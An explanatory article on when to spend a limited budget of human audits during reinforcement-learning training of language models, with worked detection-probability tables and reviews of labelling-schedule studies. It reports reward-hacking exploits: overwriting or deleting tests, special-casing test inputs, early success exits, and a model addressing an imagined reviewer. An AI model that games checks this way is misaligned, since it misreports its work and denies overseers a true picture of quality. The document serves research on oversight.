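# When to spend a fixed budget of human audits during reinforcement learning

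## What a human audit is and why its timing matters

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, for example to make a model better at writing code or answering questions helpfully. Even a small research run produces thousands of outputs, more than people can read carefully, so the scorer is usually a program or another model. People then check a sample of the scored outputs. If they can make only a fixed number of checks, they have to decide when in the run to make them.

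### The training loop

The *policy* is the model in training, and it changes at every step. At each step it receives a batch of prompts and writes one or more answers to each. A *rollout* is one answer, or the whole sequence of actions in a longer task. A *judge* scores every rollout, and the score is the training reward. The judge may be a set of software tests, a language model with grading instructions, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

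Many recent experiments turn scores into updates with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. The update makes rollouts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch. Developers save versions of the policy, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. They can inspect rollouts drawn from a checkpoint or restart training from it.

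The loop also changes what the judge has to score. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work through the case of a reward model. People compare pairs of answers from the starting model, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons. After some training, the policy's answers no longer resemble the pairs that people compared. The parameters that predict preferences best on the starting model's answers are generally not the best ones for the later policy's answers, and more comparisons of the old answers do not close the gap. (The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems realistic.)

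Software tests have a different weakness. Their gaps exist from the first step, but how often the policy's rollouts hit them changes during training. With either kind of judge, the score can keep rising while quality stalls or declines. Lambert calls this over-optimization in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward from the judge without doing what the developers wanted. An *exploit* is a particular way of doing so. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where this can happen. The policy gets a few numbers, a target and two Python files. It should fill in solution.py with an arithmetic expression that uses the numbers to reach the target. The other file, test.py, checks the expression, and the judge gives a reward of 1 if the check returns True. But the policy can edit both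 files, so it can overwrite the check to return True for anything and collect the reward without solving the problem.

Khalifa and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if the judge's reward is 1 but a separate arithmetic check, not used in training, gives 0. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on example solutions, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, it hacked in 96.3% of rollouts in one evaluation, almost always by overwriting the test. A smaller model that skipped the first stage found a different exploit, changing the target to a number it could reach.

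*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other exploits in coding tasks: deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Training reinforces these as readily as real solutions because they earn the same reward. In *SimHack* (2026), for example, the reward is 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 for code that passes either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes.

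The *hack rate* is the share of rollouts at a given step that are reward hacks. *Onset* is the first step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold, so an onset step means little without its threshold. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run, but the number of steps differs for other models and environments.

### What an audit adds

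A *gold label* is the verdict that researchers treat as true, ideally one from a careful person. An *audit* obtains a gold label for a rollout that the judge has already scored. *Drift* is how much the gap between the judge's scores and gold labels grows over training.

Judges and people can disagree a good deal on ordinary work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Some of those rejections concerned code quality, which the tests were not meant to measure. Such a gap is not necessarily drift, but it becomes drift if it widens during training.

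*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, training logs alone cannot show whether a policy is hacking the judge. Suppose the judge passes some of the rollouts in a run. Whether all the passed rollouts are correct or some are hacks, the judge gives the same scores, so the policy receives the same updates and the logs have the same distribution. Any alarm computed from the logs alone therefore goes off equally often in both cases. An audit helps where more logging does not, because it provides a gold label, which rules out every possibility that contradicts it.

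The proof covers a fixed judge that never rejects correct work, and it assumes no outside knowledge of what hacks look like. In practice, engineers have some. For example, a rollout that edits test.py is suspicious, and a program can count such edits with little compute. A *drift signal* is a measurement of this kind, which takes little compute, needs no human, and should rise when drift rises. The proof does not show how well such signals track drift, which is an empirical question.

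### Three uses of an audit

What people do with the gold label matters for the timing, because the three main uses favour different schedules.

Audits can improve the judge, because engineers can use the gold labels as new training data for a reward model or to find a test that needs repair. Ackermann and colleagues mention collecting fresh human comparisons of the current policy's answers as a remedy for an outdated reward model, but they consider this costly and slow and reweight the old comparisons instead. A better judge scores every later rollout more accurately, including the great majority that nobody audits, so the benefit depends on how much of the run remains. It also depends on which policy wrote the audited rollouts, because labels for answers the policy no longer gives may do little to improve the judge's accuracy on current answers.

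A second use of an audit is to correct the reward of the audited rollout. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a coding environment where a rollout that passes a weak test earns 3.5 and one that compiles but fails earns 0.5. If a stronger test exposes the pass as a hack, its reward drops to −2.5, as far below the failure reward as the original reward was above it. The next update pushes the policy away from the exploit.

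Correction works only if the label arrives before the update and the batch contains hacks. It also uses many labels. Each step in that experiment produced 256 rollouts, about a quarter of them hacks at the start, and the strong test checked a third of all passes. The first step therefore needed at least 20 labels, and at that rate 500 audits would last at most 25 steps. Moya and colleagues also used audits to correct training, in a toy digit-replacement task. Correctness on test prompts was 95.2% when a quarter of the accepted answers were audited and 2.2% without audits.

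People can also audit to detect drift, and then stop the run or roll it back to an earlier checkpoint. The audit label need not change any reward for this purpose, and a single discovery may be enough to act on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. They changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began.

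OpenAI was later in tracing a milder problem, described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A reward intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, but by the time it found the cause, it was already training its next model, GPT-5.5, which had the habit as well. Neither company was working to a fixed number of audits, but both cases show that delay in detection matters because developers may have to discard the training done between a problem's onset and its discovery, or live with the results.

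### The budget problem

The *audit budget*, B, is the total number of audits allowed over the whole run. Let the run have T checkpoints, and let n_t be the number of audits at checkpoint t. An *audit schedule* is a rule for choosing n_1, n_2, …, n_T so that

n_1 + n_2 + … + n_T ≤ B.

The best audit schedule depends on what the audits are for. When they are used to correct rewards or improve the judge, the goal is a good final policy, and each audit can change the hack rates at later checkpoints. Audits used to detect drift should have a high chance of finding it soon after it starts, and their schedule doesn't affect the hack rates until a person intervenes.

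*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the closest published problem to this one. Its automatic judge is a majority vote among the policy's own answers, and the true answer is available for only a limited share of the prompts over T rounds. The aim is to choose the prompts that make the best checkpoint as good as possible. Because the limit applies to the average over all rounds, a learner could in principle spend the whole budget in one round. However, the paper's method appears to apply the same share in every round, and it focuses on choosing which prompts to label. Li and colleagues also audit a fixed share of the passing rollouts at each step. Both studies are therefore more useful for deciding which rollouts to audit than for deciding when to audit.

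An early schedule puts most of B into the first checkpoints, and a late schedule puts most of it into the last ones. An even schedule sets n_t = B/T at every checkpoint. An adaptive schedule chooses each n_t during training, based on information such as the results of earlier audits or the level of a drift signal. The simplest adaptive rule is a *trigger*, which raises the audit rate when a drift signal crosses a threshold.

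### A worked example

An invented run with 10 checkpoints and a budget of 500 audits makes the schedules easier to compare. The hack rates at the checkpoints are 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 15%, 45%, 70% and 80%. The onset falls at checkpoint 6 with a threshold of 2% and at checkpoint 7 with one of 10%.

A budget of 500 human audits is plausible. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports a hand check of just over 500 random examples during a reinforcement-learning project, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) includes a budget of 500 expected human labels in its tests of model judges.

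Suppose auditors draw n rollouts at random at a checkpoint where the hack rate is h. Each rollout is clean with probability 1 − h, and all n are clean with probability (1 − h)^n. The chance of finding at least one hack is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^n.

Over several checkpoints, the probabilities of finding nothing multiply. An even schedule of 50 audits per checkpoint gives these figures:

| Checkpoint | Hack rate | Expected hacks in 50 audits | Chance of at least one at this checkpoint | Chance of at least one so far |
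|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 22% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 6 | 4% | 2 | 87% | 95% |
| 7 | 15% | 7.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 45% | 22.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 70% | 35 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 80% | 40 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

By checkpoint 5 the auditors have about a 61% chance of having seen a hack, and by checkpoint 6 about 95%. When the hack rate h is small, a 95% chance of seeing a hack at a single checkpoint takes roughly 3/h audits, or about 300 when h is 1% and about 3,000 when h is 0.1%.

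If 50 audits find one hack, the estimated hack rate is 2%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to about 11%. In the invented run, the rates at all of the first six checkpoints fall within that interval. Fifty clean audits are also weak evidence of a low rate, since they are still compatible with a rate of nearly 6%. Finding out whether the rate is 1% or 4%, and so whether to stop the run, takes many more audits than finding out whether an exploit exists.

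The formula assumes random, independent draws, so auditors can do better or worse than it suggests. A hack by definition scores well, so auditors lose nothing by skipping rollouts that the judge rejects. If the judge passes half the rollouts at checkpoint 5, the hack rate among the passes is 2%, and 50 audits of passes alone have a 64% chance of finding a hack, compared with 39% for 50 random audits. But rollouts for the same prompt may well share an exploit, in which case 50 audits spread over five prompts would be less likely to find a hack than 50 audits of 50 different prompts.

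### Experiments with a simulated human

Hardly any experiment on these questions uses human auditors throughout. Researchers use a stronger model or a test instead, because they need to repeat a training run many times, under different schedules and random seeds, and to know the true hack rate in each. Ackermann and colleagues follow a common design in which a large "gold" reward model supplies the preferences and a smaller one learns to imitate them. Li and colleagues use a full test suite, and Countdown-Code uses a few lines of arithmetic.

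Such stand-ins take almost no resources to run, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they budgeted their strong test by choice, not necessity. Human checking takes much more time. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised set of coding tasks, engineers adjudicated 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged in the last round of repairs and left 43 of them unchanged. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that the whole revision repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Labelling one rollout should be quicker than repairing a task, but if it took as long, 500 audits would occupy one engineer for more than ten working weeks.

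A simulated human also answers immediately, whereas real people take time to reach a verdict, and the policy keeps changing while they deliberate. If labels in the invented run came back one checkpoint late, the auditors would not reach their 95% chance of knowing about the exploit until checkpoint 7, when the hack rate would already be 15%. Anthropic had a similar backlog in spring 2026, when suspect training environments arrived faster than its staff could filter or fix them.

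Human auditors also make mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued that a perfect simulated teacher is unrealistic, so they built faulty ones for *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another judges mostly by the end of each clip, and a third declines to compare two poor attempts. The two learning methods they tested did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with wrong ones. The teachers stated preferences between clips and did not look for exploits, so the result applies only loosely to audits.

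Real reviewers sometimes fault good work and sometimes miss real problems. METR also showed its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Deciding whether a rollout overwrote its tests is presumably easier than deciding whether code is good enough to merge. Still, an auditor who wrongly faulted 32% of clean rollouts would report about 16 hacks in 50 audits of a policy that had none. Anthropic found that its own reviewers in some cases dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Missed hacks lower the effective hack rate in the detection formula. If the auditors in the invented run overlooked half of the hacks they audited, their chance of having recognised at least one by checkpoint 5 would fall from 61% to 38%, and their chance by checkpoint 6 would fall from 95% to 77%.

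## The case for auditing early

The main argument for auditing early is that a policy learns from its own output, so early labels change the later rollouts, including those that later audits label. In a hypothetical run of 10 checkpoints, a correction at checkpoint 1 can improve the nine that follow, while one at checkpoint 9 can improve only the last. Supporters also argue that an exploit is easiest to remove while it is rare, because training has not yet reinforced it much.

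### A labelling budget over three rounds

The closest thing to a direct test of the compounding argument comes from preference training, where each label records which of two answers is better. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) divided a fixed budget over three rounds in three different ways. They first trained LLaMA-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 10,000 public examples. In each later round, the current policy wrote eight answers to every new instruction, and the researchers selected two for comparison. Direct preference optimization then made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model. The updated policy wrote the answers for the next round.

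PairRM, a model that compares answers, replaced the human annotator. Each schedule covered 30,000 instructions in total. PairRM and GPT-4 then each compared the final policy's answers with GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of 805 instructions.

| Schedule | Instructions in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate according to PairRM | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
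| Constant | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Decreasing | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues recommend the decreasing schedule, suggesting that a larger first round produces a better policy, which then generates better answers for training in later rounds. But the gap between the decreasing and constant schedules is small, and its direction depends on the evaluator. The decreasing schedule is ahead by 0.38 percentage points, or about three instructions out of 805, when GPT-4 is the evaluator, but behind by 0.16 points, or about one instruction, when PairRM is. The increasing schedule is the worst under both. The paper gives one figure per schedule and no margin of error, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

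The experiment also measured the quality of answers, not reward hacking. The labels were themselves the training signal, so there was no separate judge for them to correct. Yang and colleagues checked whether the policy was exploiting PairRM, the simulated human, by looking for cases where the policy's win rate rose according to PairRM but fell according to GPT-4. This differs from an audit, which checks the judge.

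Another of their comparisons suggests a limit to front-loading. A policy that trained on all 30,000 instructions in a single round did worse than one that trained over three rounds on half as many labelled pairs. The three-round run also skipped the pairs that the policy already distinguished most easily, which may explain some of the difference. *RLTHF* (2025), which describes a method for adding a limited number of human labels to preference data, similarly reports that spreading the labels over several batches beat labelling everything at once by up to 4.2% by the fourth round. Splitting them into still smaller batches brought no significant benefit.

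### Whether early errors grow or fade

*Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about a related problem. In its setting, a model generates data, a verifier filters out the poor samples, and the model trains on the rest. The budget limits the total number of samples kept over all rounds. In experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning, schedules that kept more samples in each successive round beat schedules that kept the same number every round.

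The paper's simplest case helps to explain the disagreement. The model draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The verifier accepts a number x with probability exp(−x²/2κ²), so the best possible mean is 0. The accepted numbers have a mean of aθ, where

a = κ²/(σ² + κ²).

Each round therefore multiplies the existing error by a, which is less than 1, and adds new sampling noise with a variance proportional to 1/n_t, where n_t is the number of samples kept in round t. If the rounds run from 0 to T − 1, the noise from round t passes through T − 1 − t further rounds. Its contribution to the variance of the final model is proportional to

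a^(2(T − 1 − t)) / n_t.

For a fixed total budget, the sum of these contributions is smallest when n_t is proportional to a^(T − 1 − t). Because a is less than 1, the best number of audits per round grows exponentially. If σ and κ are equal, a is 1/2 and the number of audits should double every round. Over ten rounds, this puts about half of the budget in the last round.

The same algebra favours an early schedule if a is greater than 1, because early errors then grow with each round. The best n_t shrinks by a factor of a per round. If a is exactly 1, a constant schedule is best. The analogy with audits is loose, since an audit either finds an exploit or misses it and does not average out noise. But it shows that the dispute depends on whether further training corrects early errors or amplifies them.

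*Spend Wisely* defines quality as the verifier's score, so every round moves the model towards the right answer. A judge with a loophole also rewards exploiting it, and in the invented run the hack rate rises from 0.1% to 80%. The compounding argument is therefore more convincing for exploits than for ordinary mistakes, which a mostly accurate judge tends to correct anyway. It would be weaker for exploits too if policies usually recovered from early over-optimization in repeated rounds of training on human feedback.

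For ordinary quality, exactly how a budget is divided may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies how to split annotations between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and the reinforcement learning that follows. A wide range of splits came within 2–10% of the best observed result, and the range widened as models grew. These splits are between training stages rather than checkpoints, but the result is consistent with the small differences that Yang, Cui and colleagues found between their schedules.

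### Removing an exploit while it is rare

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) directly tested the timing of a correction. Xu trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, with a reward that depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct. The model came to rely on a shortcut, ignoring the order of events in the video. Xu measured this with a shortcut score, which is how often the model's answer stayed the same when the video's frames were shuffled. On 640 test questions about the order of events, the score was 0.75–0.78 for roughly the first 16 training steps, then rose to around 0.91 within about a dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

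Xu then resumed training from three checkpoints of the first run, for 50 steps each, with a penalty for correct answers that did not change when the frames were shuffled. When the penalty began before the rise, the shortcut score fell to 0.60. When it began during the rise, the score fell only to between about 0.74 and 0.78, and when it began after the shortcut was established, the score stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88.

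Part of this difference arises because the late run began at a higher score. Judging by the scores before and after the rise, the early penalty lowered the score by roughly 0.15–0.18 and the late one by roughly 0.03–0.13. The early penalty still did better, but by less than the difference in final scores.

Another of Xu's runs applied the same penalty from the first step, but the score still rose from about 0.75 to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. The early penalty did not prevent the shortcut, though continued training under the penalty removed much of it. The shortcut was already common at the start of this run. The penalty was also automatic and covered every rollout, which a small number of human audits could not do.

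Khalifa and colleagues provide a clearer example of stopping an exploit early. They removed the cheating examples, about 1.2% of the total, from the first stage of training in Countdown-Code, then ran the same reinforcement learning. The hack rate stayed near zero throughout, and the policy learned to solve about 78% of the problems without cheating. Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning also helped, but only kept the hack rate below 20%.

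Human auditors could have found this problem with about 250 random checks, which at a rate of 1.2% give a 95% chance of seeing at least one cheating example. A program could then have searched the rest for edits to the test file. Rarer exploits are much harder to find. In the invented run, the hack rate at checkpoint 1 is 0.1%, so using all 500 audits there would give only a 39% chance of seeing a hack. Auditors are therefore least likely to notice an exploit while it is rare, which may be when it is easiest to remove.

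### Decaying label rates

Front-loaded schedules were already in use before people applied reinforcement learning to large language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began, using clips of an untrained policy. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was

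2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

relative to its initial level, so it had halved after 2 million frames. Christiano and colleagues called this "label annealing". They wanted an accurate reward model from the start, but they also needed later labels because the agent kept reaching situations that the reward model had not seen.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a similar schedule. They collected 500 labels at the start and another 6,300 over 50 million steps, at a rate roughly proportional to 5,000,000/(T + 5,000,000) after T steps. By that formula, they collected about a third of the labels in the first tenth of the run and about three quarters in the first half. In most of their experiments, a program with access to the game's true score supplied the labels.

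Neither paper shows that a decaying rate is better than a constant one. Christiano and colleagues compared labels collected throughout training with labels collected only at the beginning, and Ibarz and colleagues varied the total number of labels but kept the shape of the schedule. Lee and colleagues later compared schedules directly in B-Pref. One of the original reasons for front-loading was that the Atari and robot reward models began with random weights, so they could not give useful scores until the first labels arrived. That reason is weaker when the judge is a set of software tests or a reward model that has already been trained.

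Both papers show that it is risky to stop labelling after an early batch. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels collected at the beginning of training, performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted rewards rose while their true scores collapsed, even though each reward model had learned from the full 6,800 labels. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark down an exploit once it became a significant part of the agent's behaviour. An early schedule therefore needs to keep some audits in reserve.

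Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, also front-load their labels, and they tested their method without front-loading. The method, R4, learns a reward model from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model so its ranking matches the ratings. In experiments with simulated robots, R4 collects ratings often at first and less often later. Kharyal and colleagues argue that early ratings make the reward model depend less on its random starting weights. Longer gaps later in training give the agent time to adapt to each new version of the reward model, so the next clips are more informative.

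Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with ratings from a program, removing this schedule, a sampling rule that mixes clips from high-scoring and lower-scoring attempts, or both. In two of the three tasks, R4 performed about as well with neither feature. Either one was enough to sustain performance, and using both brought small but consistent improvements. When they added the schedule to competing methods, those methods did no better and sometimes did worse. These results are weak support for front-loading in general. Their study with human raters did not test timing, because the raters judged a fixed set of clips.

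### A front-loaded schedule in the worked example

Suppose the auditors in the invented run divide their 500 audits as in the table below. The first two checkpoints get half of the audits, and the last gets only five. The final column gives the corresponding figures for the even schedule of 50 audits per checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Hack rate | Audits | Expected hacks among them | Chance of at least one so far | Same chance, even schedule |
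|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 140 | 0.14 | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 110 | 0.11 | 22% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 80 | 0.16 | 34% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 55 | 0.28 | 50% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 66% | 61% |
| 6 | 4% | 30 | 1.2 | 90% | 95% |
| 7 | 15% | 20 | 3 | over 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 45% | 12 | 5.4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 70% | 8 | 5.6 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 80% | 5 | 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

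The front-loaded schedule is ahead for the first five checkpoints. Auditors first see a hack at checkpoint 4.3 on average, compared with 4.7 under the even schedule. But by checkpoint 5 its lead has shrunk to about five percentage points, even though it has used 425 audits and the even schedule only 250. The extra audits went to checkpoints with very little to find. By checkpoint 6 the front-loaded schedule has fallen behind, and the chance that the auditors still haven't seen the exploit is 10%, twice as high as under the even schedule.

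The early lead also depends on the exploit being present from the start. If the hack rate were zero until checkpoint 6 and then jumped to 4%, the first 425 audits would find no hacks. The audits left for checkpoint 6 would have a 71% chance of catching the exploit there, compared with 87% under the even schedule.

### Auditing behaviour that has not gone wrong yet

The main objection to early auditing is that nearly all the audits examine rollouts that don't contain the exploit. In the worked example, the first 250 audits include an average of only 0.25 hacks.

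Supporters reply that these audits still improve the judge. A reward model can learn from any label, including one that confirms a good answer or shows that the judge undervalued it, and the improvement applies to every later rollout. This argument is weaker for software tests, because a correct pass gives engineers nothing to fix. Even for reward models, the benefit fades as the policy's answers change, as Ackermann and colleagues argued, and the Pong agent is an example of what can go wrong.

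Early audits also show how far the judge's scores and gold labels differed to begin with, and auditors cannot measure drift without that baseline. If the judge and the auditors disagree on 20% of rollouts at checkpoint 1, 140 audits estimate that figure to within about 7 percentage points, and 50 audits to within about 11. But the auditors need enough later audits to compare with the baseline. Five audits at checkpoint 10 would almost certainly reveal a hack rate of 80%, but they would be too few to distinguish a disagreement rate of 30% from one of 20%.

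## The case for auditing late

Auditors cannot find an exploit that the policy has not yet discovered. Supporters of late auditing add that labels on early rollouts lose value as the policy changes. They also argue that the judge is least reliable on high-scoring outputs, which are rare until the policy is well trained.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept exploiting this, and training collapsed. The reward model had the flaw from the start, but early auditors would probably have had to spot it from a few apologies with slightly inflated scores.

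### The over-optimization curve

In over-optimization, the judge's reward keeps rising while the gold reward, the score from the gold labeller, peaks and then flattens or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold labeller was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as judges, then optimized against each judge and tracked both rewards.

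They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which compares the probabilities that the two give to the same outputs. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

For best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the formula for gold reward was d(α − βd). The constants α and β depend on the judge, and larger judges had a smaller β, so gold reward declined less.

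Under the first formula, gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gains by d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. In these runs, d grew roughly in proportion to training steps, so a run that would lose all its gains by step 1,000 would peak at about step 370. Auditors who stopped before then would see a policy still improving, although the two rewards start to diverge before the peak.

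Later work extended the formula but also found curves with other shapes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward. The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible outcomes for best-of-n and similar methods: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline.

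An imperfect judge does not always make quality decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score and so still ranks every answer correctly. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome of best-of-n depends on the judge's rare, large errors. If the errors are independent of quality and follow a normal distribution, quality keeps improving as n grows. If very large errors are more common, quality reaches a plateau or eventually falls back to the average of unselected answers. In public collections of real answers, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation, but there were only 32 answers per prompt, so the selection was much milder than in a long training run.

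### How labels go stale

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy leaving the range of outputs the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

Labelling more of the starting policy's answers helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that is roughly proportional to

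√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The useful distance from the start therefore grows with log M, and ten times as many labels extend it by only about 2.3 units. The predicted dependence on M fitted well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. These experiments selected or reweighted the starting policy's answers and did not train a policy.

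Fresh labels should help more. Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict that collecting new labels and retraining the judge in each of k equal stages adds βd log k to the final gold reward, assuming α and β stay the same in every stage. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated labelling over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a large reward model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and a new, smaller judge was trained on those labels. The gap between judge and gold rewards narrowed, though improvements diminished after three rounds. In the first round, gold reward turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after further rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence.

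However, judges trained on all the labels collected so far did better than judges trained on only the newest ones. Part of the advantage came from having more data, but judges trained on a mix of old and new labels also did slightly better than judges trained on the same number of the newest labels. These results favour labelling throughout training over waiting until the end.

Direct comparisons of schedules do not favour late labelling either. Yang, Cui and colleagues tried three splits, and the increasing one, with more labels later, did worst. In B-Pref's simulated robot tasks, Lee and colleagues found no large gain from an increasing or a decaying schedule, and judged both less effective than an even one.

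### Errors on the highest-scoring outputs

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a judge that grades answers against a rubric, or list of weighted criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and supplied the gold labels. The rubric scores picked the better answer in 66.2% of pairs from the starting model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. The judge therefore often failed to identify the better of two good answers, though the lower figure does not mean it was worse than a coin toss, because ties counted as errors.

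Scoring errors matter most among high-scoring answers because training concentrates on them. When training includes a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal final policy multiplies the starting probability of an answer with score r by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ). Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. Gui and colleagues point out that with n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores.

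In Zhang and colleagues' long runs on health and finance questions, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined. Rubrics refined by comparing several excellent, varied answers delayed the decline until late in training.

If auditors drew 140 rollouts at random from the first checkpoint, only one or two would be in the top 1% of scores. They could instead generate thousands of answers from the starting policy and audit the highest-scoring ones, which weakens the case for waiting. But this search departs less from the starting policy than training can. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 10, while some of Wolf and colleagues' policies passed 200. The comparison is rough, since Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization in different methods.

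### A schedule that equalizes label density

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for collecting more labels later. In its method, a person compares pairs of trajectories, which are complete attempts at a task. The agent produces n_max trajectories, one at a time, and the person can make k_max comparisons in total.

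Suppose the person makes k_max/n_max comparisons after each new trajectory, choosing pairs at random from all trajectories so far. When there are n trajectories, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so each pair can expect

(k_max/n_max) × 1/(n(n − 1))

labels at that point. Trajectories i and j can form a pair only once the later of the two has arrived, so the expected total is a sum from n = max(i, j) to n_max. Because 1/(n(n − 1)) equals 1/(n − 1) − 1/n, all but the first and last terms cancel. The total is proportional to

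n_max/(max(i, j) − 1) − 1.

With 100 trajectories, this expression is 9 for a pair completed by the 11th trajectory and 1/9 for one completed by the 91st, so the expected number of labels is 81 times as high for the early pair.

To correct this, Bewley and Lecue collect a batch of labels after every f trajectories and require each pair to include at least one of the newest f. Every pair is then eligible in exactly one batch. Batch b has f²(2b − 1) − f eligible pairs, so its share of the labels should be

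k_b = k_max × [f²(2b − 1) − f] / [n_max(n_max − 1)].

With 500 labels, 100 trajectories and a batch after every 10 trajectories, the batch sizes round to 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The second half of the run gets 375 of the 500 labels.

This derivation does not apply to ordinary audits. The batches grow because each new trajectory can be paired with all the earlier ones, whereas an audit labels a single rollout. If auditors draw from the current checkpoint and every checkpoint produces the same number of rollouts, an even schedule already audits the same fraction of each checkpoint's rollouts.

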